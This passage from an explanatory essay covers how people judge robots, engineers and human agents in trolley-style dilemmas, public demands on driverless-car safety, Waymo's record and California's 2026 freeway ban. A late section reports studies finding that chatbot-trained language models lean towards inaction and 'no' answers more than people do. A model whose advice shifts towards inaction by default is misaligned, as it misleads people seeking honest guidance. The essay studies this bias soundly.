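| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The first two rows agree with the larger studies by Malle and his colleagues, since the difference in the last column could easily be due to chance. But merely mentioning the engineers made people about 9 percentage points less likely to say that the robot is allowed to switch the train and 10 points less likely to say that it should, both statistically significant differences. When people judged the engineers, the share who said that switching should happen was 13 points lower than for the robot alone. The share who said it was allowed was 8 points lower, just short of significance (p = 0.053).

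The evidence that people hold engineers to a stricter standard than the repairman is weaker, because the 8-point gaps between them were borderline significant on both questions. Mentioning the programmers made people more reluctant to switch the train, but clear majorities still favoured switching it in all four versions.

Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. The first is that programming the robot turns a tragic exception into a policy. The repairman faces one emergency, but the engineers decide in advance that the robot will kill one person to save four whenever such an emergency occurs. The second is that people object to letting a machine make life-and-death decisions, whatever it decides. Someone could hold both views, and refuse to delegate the decision because they think no rule could adequately cover it.

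If people dislike turning the sacrifice into a policy, we would expect them to judge the engineers most harshly, because the engineers make the policy. People did judge the engineers slightly more harshly when asked what should happen, but not when asked what is permissible. The explanation also works only if people overlook that leaving the train alone would be a policy too, and would kill four miners each time.

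The share of participants who thought that the train should be switched was highest when the robot seemed to decide for itself, even though objections to delegation should have appeared in that version. An objection to robots making such decisions was the main or secondary theme in the written reasons of 7.6% of those who judged the robot alone and 12.4% of those who judged the programmed robot. Perhaps the word "programmed" reminded people that the robot could not really weigh one life against four. But only 5.6% of those judging the engineers raised the objection, although they were no more likely to approve of switching than those judging the programmed robot. Objections to delegation therefore explain the result for the programmed robot better than the result for the engineers.

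In their written reasons, some participants distinguished killing the one miner from letting the four die. One wrote that the repairman who switches the train "alone is responsible for killing the single miner". This theme appeared in 14.2% of answers about the repairman and 12.0% of those about the engineers, but in only 7.2% of answers about either robot. People may find the distinction more natural when judging a human. Chen and Xie treat these figures as tentative, partly because they used an AI system to identify the themes and sort the answers.

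The two questions also drew unexpectedly conflicting answers. Of the 333 people who called switching impermissible, 89 said that it should happen anyway. Chen and Xie explain this in Cushman's terms, suggesting that people have a model-free response against killing the miner and a model-based evaluation in favour of saving the four, and that neither cancels the other. Those participants might also have meant that both options were wrong and that killing one was the lesser wrong. Either way, an experiment that asks only one of the questions can give a misleading picture of what people want a machine to do.

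Chen and Xie did not ask how much blame the engineers would deserve if the robot left the train alone. They asked what people would permit in advance, so their result cannot show whether naming the programmers would lower or raise the extra blame for inaction. The story also did not specify whether the engineers had written an explicit rule or trained the robot on examples. People might be stricter about a rule, because somebody chose its exact content.

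### When a person and a car share the driving

Many cars can steer and brake themselves while a human driver watches and takes over if necessary. In others, the person drives and the software intervenes to prevent a crash. The supervisor, whether human or software, can err by intervening unnecessarily or by failing to intervene when needed. The first error is an act and the second is an omission, but both are mistakes rather than deliberate sacrifices.

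Awad and colleagues, who ran the 42-country study, compared blame for acting and for failing to act in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). In their stories, a car kills a pedestrian while a primary driver is in control and a secondary driver can take over. Either driver can be a human or a machine. In a bad intervention, the primary driver is on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly takes over and hits the pedestrian. In a missed intervention, the primary driver is about to hit the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing.

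After a bad intervention, where only the secondary driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. After a missed intervention, where both drivers had made a mistake, people blamed the machine less than the human, whether the machine was driving or supervising. Awad and colleagues warned that the public might react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that juries might therefore set poor safety standards for them.

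This need not contradict the research on the mine, in which people blamed a robot more than a repairman for failing to intervene. The repairman and the robot never appear in the same story, so blaming one can't reduce the blame on the other. In their third study, Meier and colleagues found that people who blamed one party more blamed the other less. This held in both directions between human and machine, so it explains why blame might shift but not why it should shift towards the driver.

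A driver's duty may be the missing part of the explanation. A driver who is supposed to watch the road has a duty to act, like the man who had promised to water the plants. The repairman in the mine has such a duty only in a loose sense, and fulfilling it would mean killing somebody. Overriding a car that is about to hit a pedestrian normally doesn't require sacrificing anyone, so there is less reason to sympathise with a driver who fails to do it.

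Duty cannot be the whole explanation, because people also blamed the human more when the human was driving and the software failed to step in. The distinction between acts and omissions could explain that result, since the driver caused the danger and the software only failed to prevent the death. But it does not explain why people blamed the human more when the software caused the danger and the human failed to prevent it.

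Li and colleagues (2016) and Pöllänen and colleagues (2020) also found that people give the machine a moderate share of the blame for car accidents. People blamed a self-driving car more than an ordinary car, but less than the driver of an ordinary car. In Li's study, blame increased most for the manufacturer and the government when the car was autonomous, so some of the blame that would have gone to a driver seems to go to them instead.

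### Why would people excuse a human for doing nothing?

Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people may blame a robot more than a human for failing to act because they are more lenient towards the human, not because they hold the robot to a higher standard. On this view, people can imagine standing at the switch, unable to bring themselves to kill the one miner, so they make allowances for the repairman. They find it harder to imagine why a robot would hesitate.

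The responses of people who had said that the agent may open the chute support this idea well. When they then learned that it had stayed shut, they blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human, in both Japan and the United States. Although they had approved of the sacrifice before they knew the decision, they seem to have understood when a human refused to make it. But the experiment did not measure sympathy directly, and people might also have excused the repairman because they thought he could go to prison.

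If sympathy explains the difference, a robot that looks more human might attract sympathy too. The 2016 experiments found some evidence of this. When a drawing gave the robot a human appearance, people's pattern of blame was close to the one for the repairman, although the text was the same as for the mechanical robot. But the direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant in the first experiment. People also judged an AI without a robot body much as they judged the repairman. Sympathy is a hard way to explain that result, because a computer built into the mine seems unlikely to attract more of it than a robot walking around in it.

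*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* suggests that most people have no clear picture of an AI and so rely on their general sense of right and wrong. That may be true, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. They also thought a mechanical robot might seem more rational to people and "less affected by guilt or social reputation". If the robot feels no guilt, it has no obvious excuse for letting four people die to avoid killing one.

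A strange appearance may sometimes make people more opposed to a machine sacrificing one person for several, rather than more in favour of it. Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, used realistic pictures of robots, some of them unsettling. People condemned utilitarian decisions more when an unsettling robot made them than when a human or a pleasant-looking robot did. Unsettling robots gained more approval when they made deontological decisions.

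Another explanation concerns how much ability people think a machine has. Psychologists distinguish agency, the capacity to plan and act, from experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) reports that people judged machines more as they would humans when they thought the machines had more agency, but not when they thought the machines had more experience. This is a problem for the explanation from sympathy, since it is easier to sympathise with something that can feel fear.

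The difference in agency matters partly because people consider intentions when they judge humans. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* reports that people were less forgiving of machines than of humans after accidents, especially when someone was physically hurt. A human who causes an accident can say he meant no harm, but if people think a machine has no intentions worth considering, they have little to judge except the result.

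That would explain the 2015 experiment well. One miner dies if the train is switched and four die if it is not, so someone who judged a robot by results would be more lenient when it acted and harsher when it did not. The explanation fits the later experiments less well, because in those people blamed the human and the robot about equally for acting. If people instead sympathise with the human who hesitates, blame should differ only for inaction, as Komatsu and colleagues found.

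People might also expect a robot to be better at the job, and so be less forgiving when it fails to act. A repair robot can't lose its nerve, so if it leaves the train alone, it may seem to have malfunctioned. But in the 2016 experiments, people rated the repairman higher than any of the machines on a scale that combined trustworthiness, reliability, intelligence and popularity. People disapproved of the AI doctors withdrawing life support partly because they thought an AI was less competent and less able to explain its decision. Such doubts about competence could make people reluctant to let a machine act.

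The last explanation is that people are judging the robot's programmers. In three American studies, about 32% of participants refused to treat the robot as a proper target of moral judgement or moved the blame to its designers, compared with 16% in Komatsu's first Japanese experiment. Programmers are unlikely to get much of the sympathy that people feel for the repairman because, as Chen and Xie point out, programmers have time to think before they decide. If people saw the robot's inaction as the programmers' decision, they might blame it more than the repairman's inaction for that reason alone.

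But mentioning the programmers also made people less willing to approve of the sacrifice, so the maker of a driverless car could be criticized for either choice. If the car stays on course and kills five pedestrians, people may be less willing to excuse it than a driver who froze. Some of the same people may also object to the rule if the maker announces that the car will turn and kill one person instead.

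## Why do people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers?

A government that licenses driverless cars changes the risks on every road for years, whereas a repair robot in a mine faces a single emergency. Surveys suggest that many people want the cars to be several times as safe as human drivers, although even slightly safer cars would reduce deaths.

### Whose deaths are at stake?

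An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). If, for illustration, machines took over all the driving and halved this toll, about 18,320 people would still die each year.

If driverless cars cut the number of deaths from 36,640 to 18,320, most of the people who died would probably have lived if humans had kept driving. A crash depends on exactly where people are at a particular second, and machines would brake, turn and arrive at different moments from human drivers. If the two groups of victims were random draws from a population of about 340 million, only about two people would be in both. The real overlap would be larger, because some people spend far more time on dangerous roads than others, but most of the victims would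 still be different people. Like the vaccine that killed children who would have survived the flu, driverless cars would save many people but kill others.

Driverless cars would replace human drivers gradually, so crash reports would show which deaths involved a driverless car. Anyone could name those victims and trace their deaths to the decision to license the cars. If the government withheld the licence, the people killed in ordinary crashes would have names too, but nobody could tell, even afterwards, which of them driverless cars would have saved. The people who would have been saved are statistical victims of the decision. Officials can therefore expect questions about particular deaths if they approve the licence, but probably not if they leave the application undecided.

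News coverage adds to this imbalance. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin describes a power cut in San Francisco that left driverless taxis standing at dark junctions. No car crashed and nobody was hurt, but the local news featured the incident and a city politician called for a hearing. Slotkin adds that on an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes involving human drivers, without attracting such attention. The official estimate for 2025 works out at about 100 a day.

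### How much safer do people want the cars to be?

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) gave an early estimate in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, a survey of 499 people in China that first appeared online in 2018. Claims Journal (2018) reported that the public would not accept driverless cars unless they were four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. The researchers were more cautious, describing their result in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, as coming from "a single survey, not conclusive".

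The researchers used a survey to estimate how many times safer people wanted self-driving cars to be, without asking them directly. One group rated whether they could accept various risks from human-driven cars, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and the other rated the same risks for self-driving cars. The researchers worked out how rare deaths would have to be for a given share of each group to accept the risk, then compared the two figures.

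Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found much the same ratio. The table shows the yearly number of road deaths per million people that half of each group would accept.

| Country | Accepted with human drivers | Accepted with self-driving cars | Actual road deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10 | 2.2 | 85 |
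| China | 2.1 | 0.5 | 188 |

In South Korea, the ratio was about 4.5 (10 divided by 2.2). Averaged over several levels of acceptance, it was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. The ratio for injuries was lower, at 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

The last column makes the well-known ratio harder to interpret. Half of the South Koreans would accept no more than 10 deaths per million from human drivers, but the actual figure was more than eight times that, and people there still use cars. If we took the answers literally, self-driving cars would have to be about 38 times as safe as actual South Korean traffic and about 376 times as safe as actual Chinese traffic. People evidently tolerate risks that they call unacceptable in surveys. The ratio is good evidence that these participants were stricter about machines, but a government can't use it to determine how safe self-driving cars must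 be for the public to accept them.

### Confidence in human drivers

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) used three studies of 4,566 Americans to look for the reasons people want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. In the first, they asked people how safe a driverless car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in one that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. Half of the participants said that at least 66% of accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did, and those who rated their own driving more highly wanted safer cars.

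A careful driver can have a good reason to refuse a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. If a fifth of drivers caused half of all crashes, the other four-fifths would crash at 62.5% of the average rate. A car that crashed 10% less than average would then crash 44% more often than they do. They would be safer driving themselves, even though there would be fewer crashes if everybody switched. Most drivers in this example could also truthfully say they have fewer crashes than average.

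In their second study, Shariff and colleagues asked people to rank themselves against other drivers, and the typical participant claimed to drive more safely than 76% of them. Drivers can't all be in the top quarter, so many people must overestimate how safely they drive. The researchers call this illusory superiority, or the better-than-average effect.

The third study tested whether overconfidence makes people demand safer machines. The researchers told about half of 1,925 participants that most people wrongly believe they are better than average. This lowered that group's average rating of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They became less strict about human taxi drivers, but their demands on driverless cars did not fall significantly. The message corrected only some of their overconfidence, which may still contribute to those demands.

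On average, participants in the study by Shariff and colleagues wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%. So most of the demand for better-than-average driving applied to humans as well. The researchers attribute the remaining difference to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person.

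### Distrust and betrayal

Apparent algorithm aversion could also be disbelief that the car is as safe as claimed. In another study by Liu and colleagues, 292 Chinese students imagined riding either with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, and read that the driver or car was as safe as the average human driver. Students found the risk less acceptable in the self-driving car. Their lower trust in the car accounted for this, but their fear and dread did not. In a further study, lower trust and stronger negative feelings helped explain why people were less willing to ride in a self-driving car.

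This is some evidence that the demand for safety doesn't come mainly from an emotional alarm like the one Greene describes in the footbridge dilemma. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who distrust the car for some other reason may rate it as both less trustworthy and riskier.

Distrust can also be reasonable. Most passengers have years of experience with human drivers, but they have to rely on a company or a researcher for a new machine's safety record. They may not believe a claim that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver. The surveys by Liu and Shariff cannot fully separate this doubt from a dislike of algorithms, since both make people demand a larger margin of safety.

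People may also resent harm from something that was supposed to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, who called this betrayal aversion. Participants awarded higher punitive damages to victims of a fire if a smoke alarm had caused it than if a refrigerator had. They also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Companies that advertise driverless cars as lifesavers may therefore provoke more anger when one of their cars kills somebody.

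### Does omission bias explain the demand?

Omission bias would make people object more to deaths resulting from licensing the cars than to deaths resulting from keeping them off the road. The vaccine preference fits this, because a harmful vaccine injures the patient directly, while an ineffective one fails to prevent harm from the disease. But the preference also fits betrayal aversion, and people may just have disliked the extra complication.

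The surveys about cars do not isolate how the difference between acts and omissions affects people's views on policy. Liu's participants rated two kinds of traffic, but nobody asked them whether a government should replace one with the other. Shariff's participants were choosing a ride for themselves. Someone might refuse to ride in a driverless taxi but still think the government should license it, or might happily ride in one but worry about pedestrians who never agreed to the risk.

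People also demand more safety than omission bias alone seems to explain. In Ritov and Baron's study, the typical reluctant parent treated one death from the vaccine like two deaths from flu. A bias of that size would lead people to require driverless cars to be twice as safe as human drivers, not four or five times as safe. The comparison is rough, because the researchers used different methods in different countries, but it suggests that distrust or something else also contributes.

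A better test would keep the number of deaths the same and change only what the government has to do. Half of the participants could read that humans do all the driving and the government must decide whether to license machines, and the other half that machines do all the driving and the government must decide whether to bring human drivers back. People who distrust machines should oppose them in both versions, while people with omission bias should prefer whichever arrangement already exists. But people might prefer the existing arrangement only because it is familiar, so a third version could describe a licence that expires automatically, removing the cars from the roads unless the government renews it.

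People's views may also have changed since these surveys. Shariff and colleagues noted that passengers can quickly become comfortable once they have ridden in a driverless car, and few people could ride in one when the researchers collected their data. But in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman cites a survey from early 2025 in which most people were still afraid of the technology.

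### What did the safety record look like in 2026?

By 2026, people could compare their fears about driverless cars with the record of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (841 fewer) and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

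The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison of self-driving cars and human drivers. Companies had to report even minor scrapes by self-driving cars, whereas human drivers fail to report around half of their crashes. To make the comparison fair, the institute's researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

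IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The comparison covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The injury crash rate was 81% lower overall, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

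This agreement is good evidence against the claim that Waymo invented its advantage, but it doesn't extend to every driverless car. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they do not publish how far their cars have driven. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) state in *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the institute's announcement, that the results apply only to the vehicles they studied. We also can't multiply the national death toll by Waymo's percentages, because the company drives in a few cities and its comparison leaves out freeways.

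Deaths are harder to measure than injuries because they are much rarer. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts the American rate at about one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect nearly three deaths in 275 million miles, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. A fleet would therefore have to drive about that far without a death before we could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo has nearly reached that distance, but its main comparison with human drivers combines deaths with serious injuries, so we can't tell from it whether the cars would pass this test. Software updates add to the problem because versions no longer in use drove some of the miles.

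### Why did California take the cars off its freeways?

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three of the cars had entered a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame six days earlier. Another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The department called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

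Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company had already suspended them once that year, after similar incidents in May, and gradually resumed them from late July. Its taxis continued to give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. Later in November, Waymo issued two recalls, which *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) links to closed freeway lanes and people directing traffic by hand.

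The 82% figure describes city streets, so it is weak evidence about freeways, and the same fault had returned after Waymo tried to correct it. A car that drives into a closed lane at freeway speed could kill a road worker, even if none has yet. The ban therefore doesn't prove that regulators ignore statistics. The department could think Waymo should fix this problem first without believing that its cars were more dangerous than human drivers overall.

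Omission bias also doesn't easily explain the ban. The regulator acted to remove cars that were already on the freeways, and leaving them there would have been the omission. If some passengers then took longer trips with human drivers and died in crashes, the ban would have its own statistical victims. But Waymo had offered freeway rides in California for only a year, so officials may still have thought of human driving as the norm.

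Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks matching human drivers' safety is a reasonable starting point. But he told Fortune that as the cars spread, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer", which is partly a prediction about what the public will tolerate. Reimer blames some of the public's expectations on companies that present the cars as a finished product, even though remote staff still help them out of difficulties.

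### The case against waiting

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, a report by the research organisation RAND, makes the best-known case for allowing driverless cars on the road early. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared policies that would admit the cars when they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They concluded that admitting them when they were only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

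Early driverless cars would prevent some deaths at once, and experience with them could help engineers improve them sooner, which would save more lives. If cars 10% safer than human drivers replaced every driver tomorrow, they would prevent 3,664 deaths a year, based on the 36,640 road deaths of 2025. If cars 90% safer were ten years away, waiting for them instead would lead to 36,640 more deaths over the decade, even if experience with the early cars did not help engineers at all.

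In 2016, Kalra even considered allowing cars on the road before they were as safe as human drivers, because they might improve fast enough to save more lives eventually. But she also warned that crashes could cause a public backlash strong enough to stop the industry. That risk is the main weakness of the argument. In the same example, cars that were 90% safer would prevent 32,976 deaths a year, so a backlash that delayed them by a little over 13 months would lose as many lives as the early cars had saved in ten years.

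Whether early deployment saves lives therefore depends partly on how people react to crashes, as well as on how often the cars crash. Shariff and colleagues add that licensing the cars saves nobody if people refuse to use them. A government needn't adopt whatever threshold people name in a survey, but it has to take public distrust into account, because distrust can affect the number of deaths even if it is mistaken.

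### Why fewer deaths may not be enough

Koopman does not object to imperfect driverless cars, and he agrees that they should cause no more harm overall than human drivers. But he calls this standard only a starting point, because total harm does not show who bears the risk or how the cars cause harm.

Koopman imagines that driverless cars remove all risk to their passengers but triple the number of pedestrians who die. The United States had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, so the number would rise to 22,566. That is still far fewer than the roughly 40,000 total road deaths, and a government that looked only at the total would welcome the change. But wealthy passengers would be safer while people who could not afford the taxis faced three times the danger on foot. He therefore wants a separate rule that the cars must not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group.

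This is a strong objection to relying on one number, but Waymo's record shows no sign that its cars have shifted risk onto pedestrians or cyclists. By the company's count, they had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. A rule against shifting risk would be a reason to keep publishing such figures, but not to take these cars off city streets.

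In another of Koopman's examples, driverless cars reduce American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a car speeding through a red light. He thinks the public would rightly refuse to call this a success. The example is persuasive partly because engineers could surely stop the cars from running red lights. If they could not, going back to human drivers would mean 30,000 more deaths a year, and Koopman's verdict would be much less clearly right.

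Koopman also wants to rule out negligent driving, meaning behaviour for which a human driver could lose their licence, even if nobody has been hurt. He proposes a list of minimum requirements that a car must meet in full, so a low crash rate could not make up for passing stopped school buses or blocking fire engines. This makes his approach resemble a deontological view. But he sees no reason to wait for perfection once the cars meet every requirement.

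Koopman's approach would work best if companies could meet the extra requirements quickly. If one requirement kept a safer fleet off the road for years, people would die while the company tried to meet it, and defenders of the requirement would have to say how many deaths it was worth. Koopman rejects such trade-offs between requirements, but he leaves room to argue about where to set each threshold, and that argument would raise the same question.

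### Would a human driver have done better?

Koopman makes some claims about what people ought to accept and others about what they will accept. His most pessimistic prediction about what they will accept is in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, where he expects people to judge each crash by asking whether they would have avoided it themselves. The company then gets no credit for crashes that never happened, and most of the people judging it believe they are better drivers than average.

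In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi could have stopped in time if it had reacted faster than an alert human, but it hit her at nearly full speed. It stopped, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Koopman guesses that people will find the dragging hardest to forgive, because no reasonable driver would have done it.

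An observer with omission bias would also condemn the dragging more than the failure to brake in time, since the car started moving again and injured her further. The two explanations predict different reactions when a car does nothing in a situation where any human would have acted. For example, a car might roll slowly towards a child on a sledge because its software doesn't recognise the sledge. Koopman's account predicts outrage, while omission bias alone would predict a milder reaction than if the car had swerved into the child. The mine robot research suggests that Koopman may be right, because people were less forgiving of a machine that failed to act than of a human who failed to act.

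### Who pays for a crash that nobody prevented?

Courts and insurers also deal with crashes one at a time. Koopman notes that blame after an ordinary crash mainly serves to settle who pays, and that American states have different rules for crashes that several people helped cause. If driverless cars halved US road deaths, their makers could face claims over many of the 18,320 remaining deaths. They could not reduce the damages by citing the lives their cars had saved.

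A company that doesn't release a safer car avoids this liability. The families of people who die in ordinary crashes can seek compensation from the drivers, but they would struggle to hold the company responsible, because nobody could show that its car would have been there instead. Baron and Ritov noted that vaccine makers faced the same imbalance in American courts.

This could discourage a company from releasing a car that would save lives. But total compensation might still fall, since there would be fewer victims. Makers would take over costs that drivers and their insurers pay now, and could recover them through the price of a car or a ride. That would be harder if juries punished makers more heavily than human drivers, as they might if they saw a crash as a betrayal.

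A driverless car can also fail to prevent a crash that is somebody else's fault. In Koopman's example, another driver runs a red light, and the driverless car has time to stop but doesn't. Because the other driver broke the law, a court might put most or all of the blame on them. Koopman would still count the crash against the driverless car, because a careful driver would have avoided it. He objects to companies that treat a crash as irrelevant whenever they can blame someone else.

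Traffic law has begun to cover driverless cars' violations even when nobody is hurt. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules in April 2026, and ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that they allow citations for moving violations. Koopman told the broadcaster that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company, and that what matters is what happens afterwards. A citation requires a violation, so the car that had time to stop at the junction would not get one. Waymo's published comparison does include such crashes, because the company counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

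## How do machines choose when every option puts someone at risk, and how should they?

A licence to put driverless cars on the road does not settle what a car should do when every manoeuvre would put somebody at risk. Outsiders can rarely see how a company's driving software makes such choices, but they can put moral questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

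### What language models advise

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared the answers of four language models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) with those of 285 Americans. The dilemmas were more realistic than trolley cases. They included whether to allow an assisted suicide and whether to report unethical practices, according to Dolan (2025) in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, so they were not simply more deontological.

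The researchers also asked about choices between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't, which means much of their apparent altruism was a preference for inaction.

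The models also had a bias towards the word "no". A model might answer "no" when asked whether you should leave an important call to help your roommate, and "no" again when asked whether you should stay on the call. In dilemmas adapted from an online advice forum, the wording shifted answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

To find out where these biases come from, Cheung and her colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained for use as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version without that training did not, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training seems to be the source, at least for Llama. Perhaps the people who rate a chatbot's answers judge bad advice to act more harshly than bad advice to wait, which would teach the model their own omission bias.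 The experiment did not test this.

A model's answer to a single dilemma is weak evidence of a settled moral view. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models changed their answers when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Models from the same company can also disagree. For *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), researchers asked two OpenAI models for advice on Switch and Footbridge, 1,000 times each. GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and never answered yes to pushing the man. o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, answered yes to the lever 99.2% of the time and to the push 40.1% of the time. This seems to fit Greene's original claim that reasoning favours utilitarian judgements, but the two models differ in more than how much they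 reason.

### Asking the same question in reverse

A model's advice against acting may reflect a bias toward inaction itself or a preference for the outcome that inaction produces. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces OMIT, a set of 218 paired dilemmas designed to distinguish the two. Both versions of a dilemma have the same two possible outcomes, but doing nothing leads to a different one in each.

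In one example, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is lying badly injured by the road. You are with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if you say so, and you choose whether to say so. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and you choose whether to stop them. The table shows the four possible pairs of choices.

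| Have your friend kill the deer? | Stop your friend from killing it? | What happens to the deer | How OMIT counts the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly in both versions | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Goes on suffering in both versions | Consistent |
| No | No | Suffers in the first, dies in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies in the first, suffers in the second | Action bias |

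Lee and colleagues give a medical example of why omission bias matters. A model with this bias might advise going ahead with an operation that is already scheduled, but advise against scheduling the same operation for the same patient if it were not.

They tested 13 models, with the following results for eight of them.

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
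| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

When two models came from the same family, the larger one showed less omission bias. In the Llama family, for example, the rate was 49.1% for the smaller model and 11.0% for the larger. Gemini 2.0 Flash often made the opposite mistake and intervened in both versions, so a low rate of omission bias doesn't always mean that a model is consistent. None of the 13 models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the table may overstate the bias in the newest ones.

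The figures also come from unusually hard cases. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer each dilemma according to five moral theories, including utilitarianism and deontology, and kept only dilemmas in which at least two theories consistently supported opposite outcomes. The first eight models they tested showed omission bias at an average rate of about 17% in a random sample of all the dilemmas they had written, compared with 30% in the final set.

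A more serious problem is that "no" always means doing nothing in OMIT. Cheung and colleagues found that models tend to say "no", and here that tendency would look like omission bias. The researchers could separate the two by also asking, "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where doing nothing would require a "yes".

Answering "no" twice is not necessarily a mistake either. You might think you have no right to order the deer's death or to overrule a friend who knows more about it. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure does not show whether acting or not acting is morally better. Advice about an operation is harder to defend if it changes depending on whether somebody has already booked the operation.

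The researchers tried four ways of reducing the bias in the first eight models. Telling the models to think step by step cut the average rate from 30% to 14%, and asking them to state a moral principle first cut it to about 21%. The rate rose to 40% when models gave a provisional answer and then argued against it, and to 57% when they gave a provisional answer and then imagined the reversed case. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model which has already answered "no" uses any further reasoning to justify that answer. The two methods that reduced the bias also had a drawback, because they made models more likely to intervene in both versions.

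### What do people want a driverless car to do?

A chatbot's advice about a deer is almost no guide to how a car will drive. Driving software turns readings from cameras and other sensors into steering and braking; it doesn't answer yes-or-no questions. Engineers have to decide what the software should aim for, and psychologists have tried to inform that decision by asking the public.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) found in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* that people approved in principle of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians. But they were less keen to buy such a car, especially when they imagined a family member riding in it. They also disapproved of laws requiring cars to behave this way, and said such a law would make them less likely to buy a driverless car at all. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, a law meant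 to save lives could therefore lead to more deaths by keeping people in ordinary cars.

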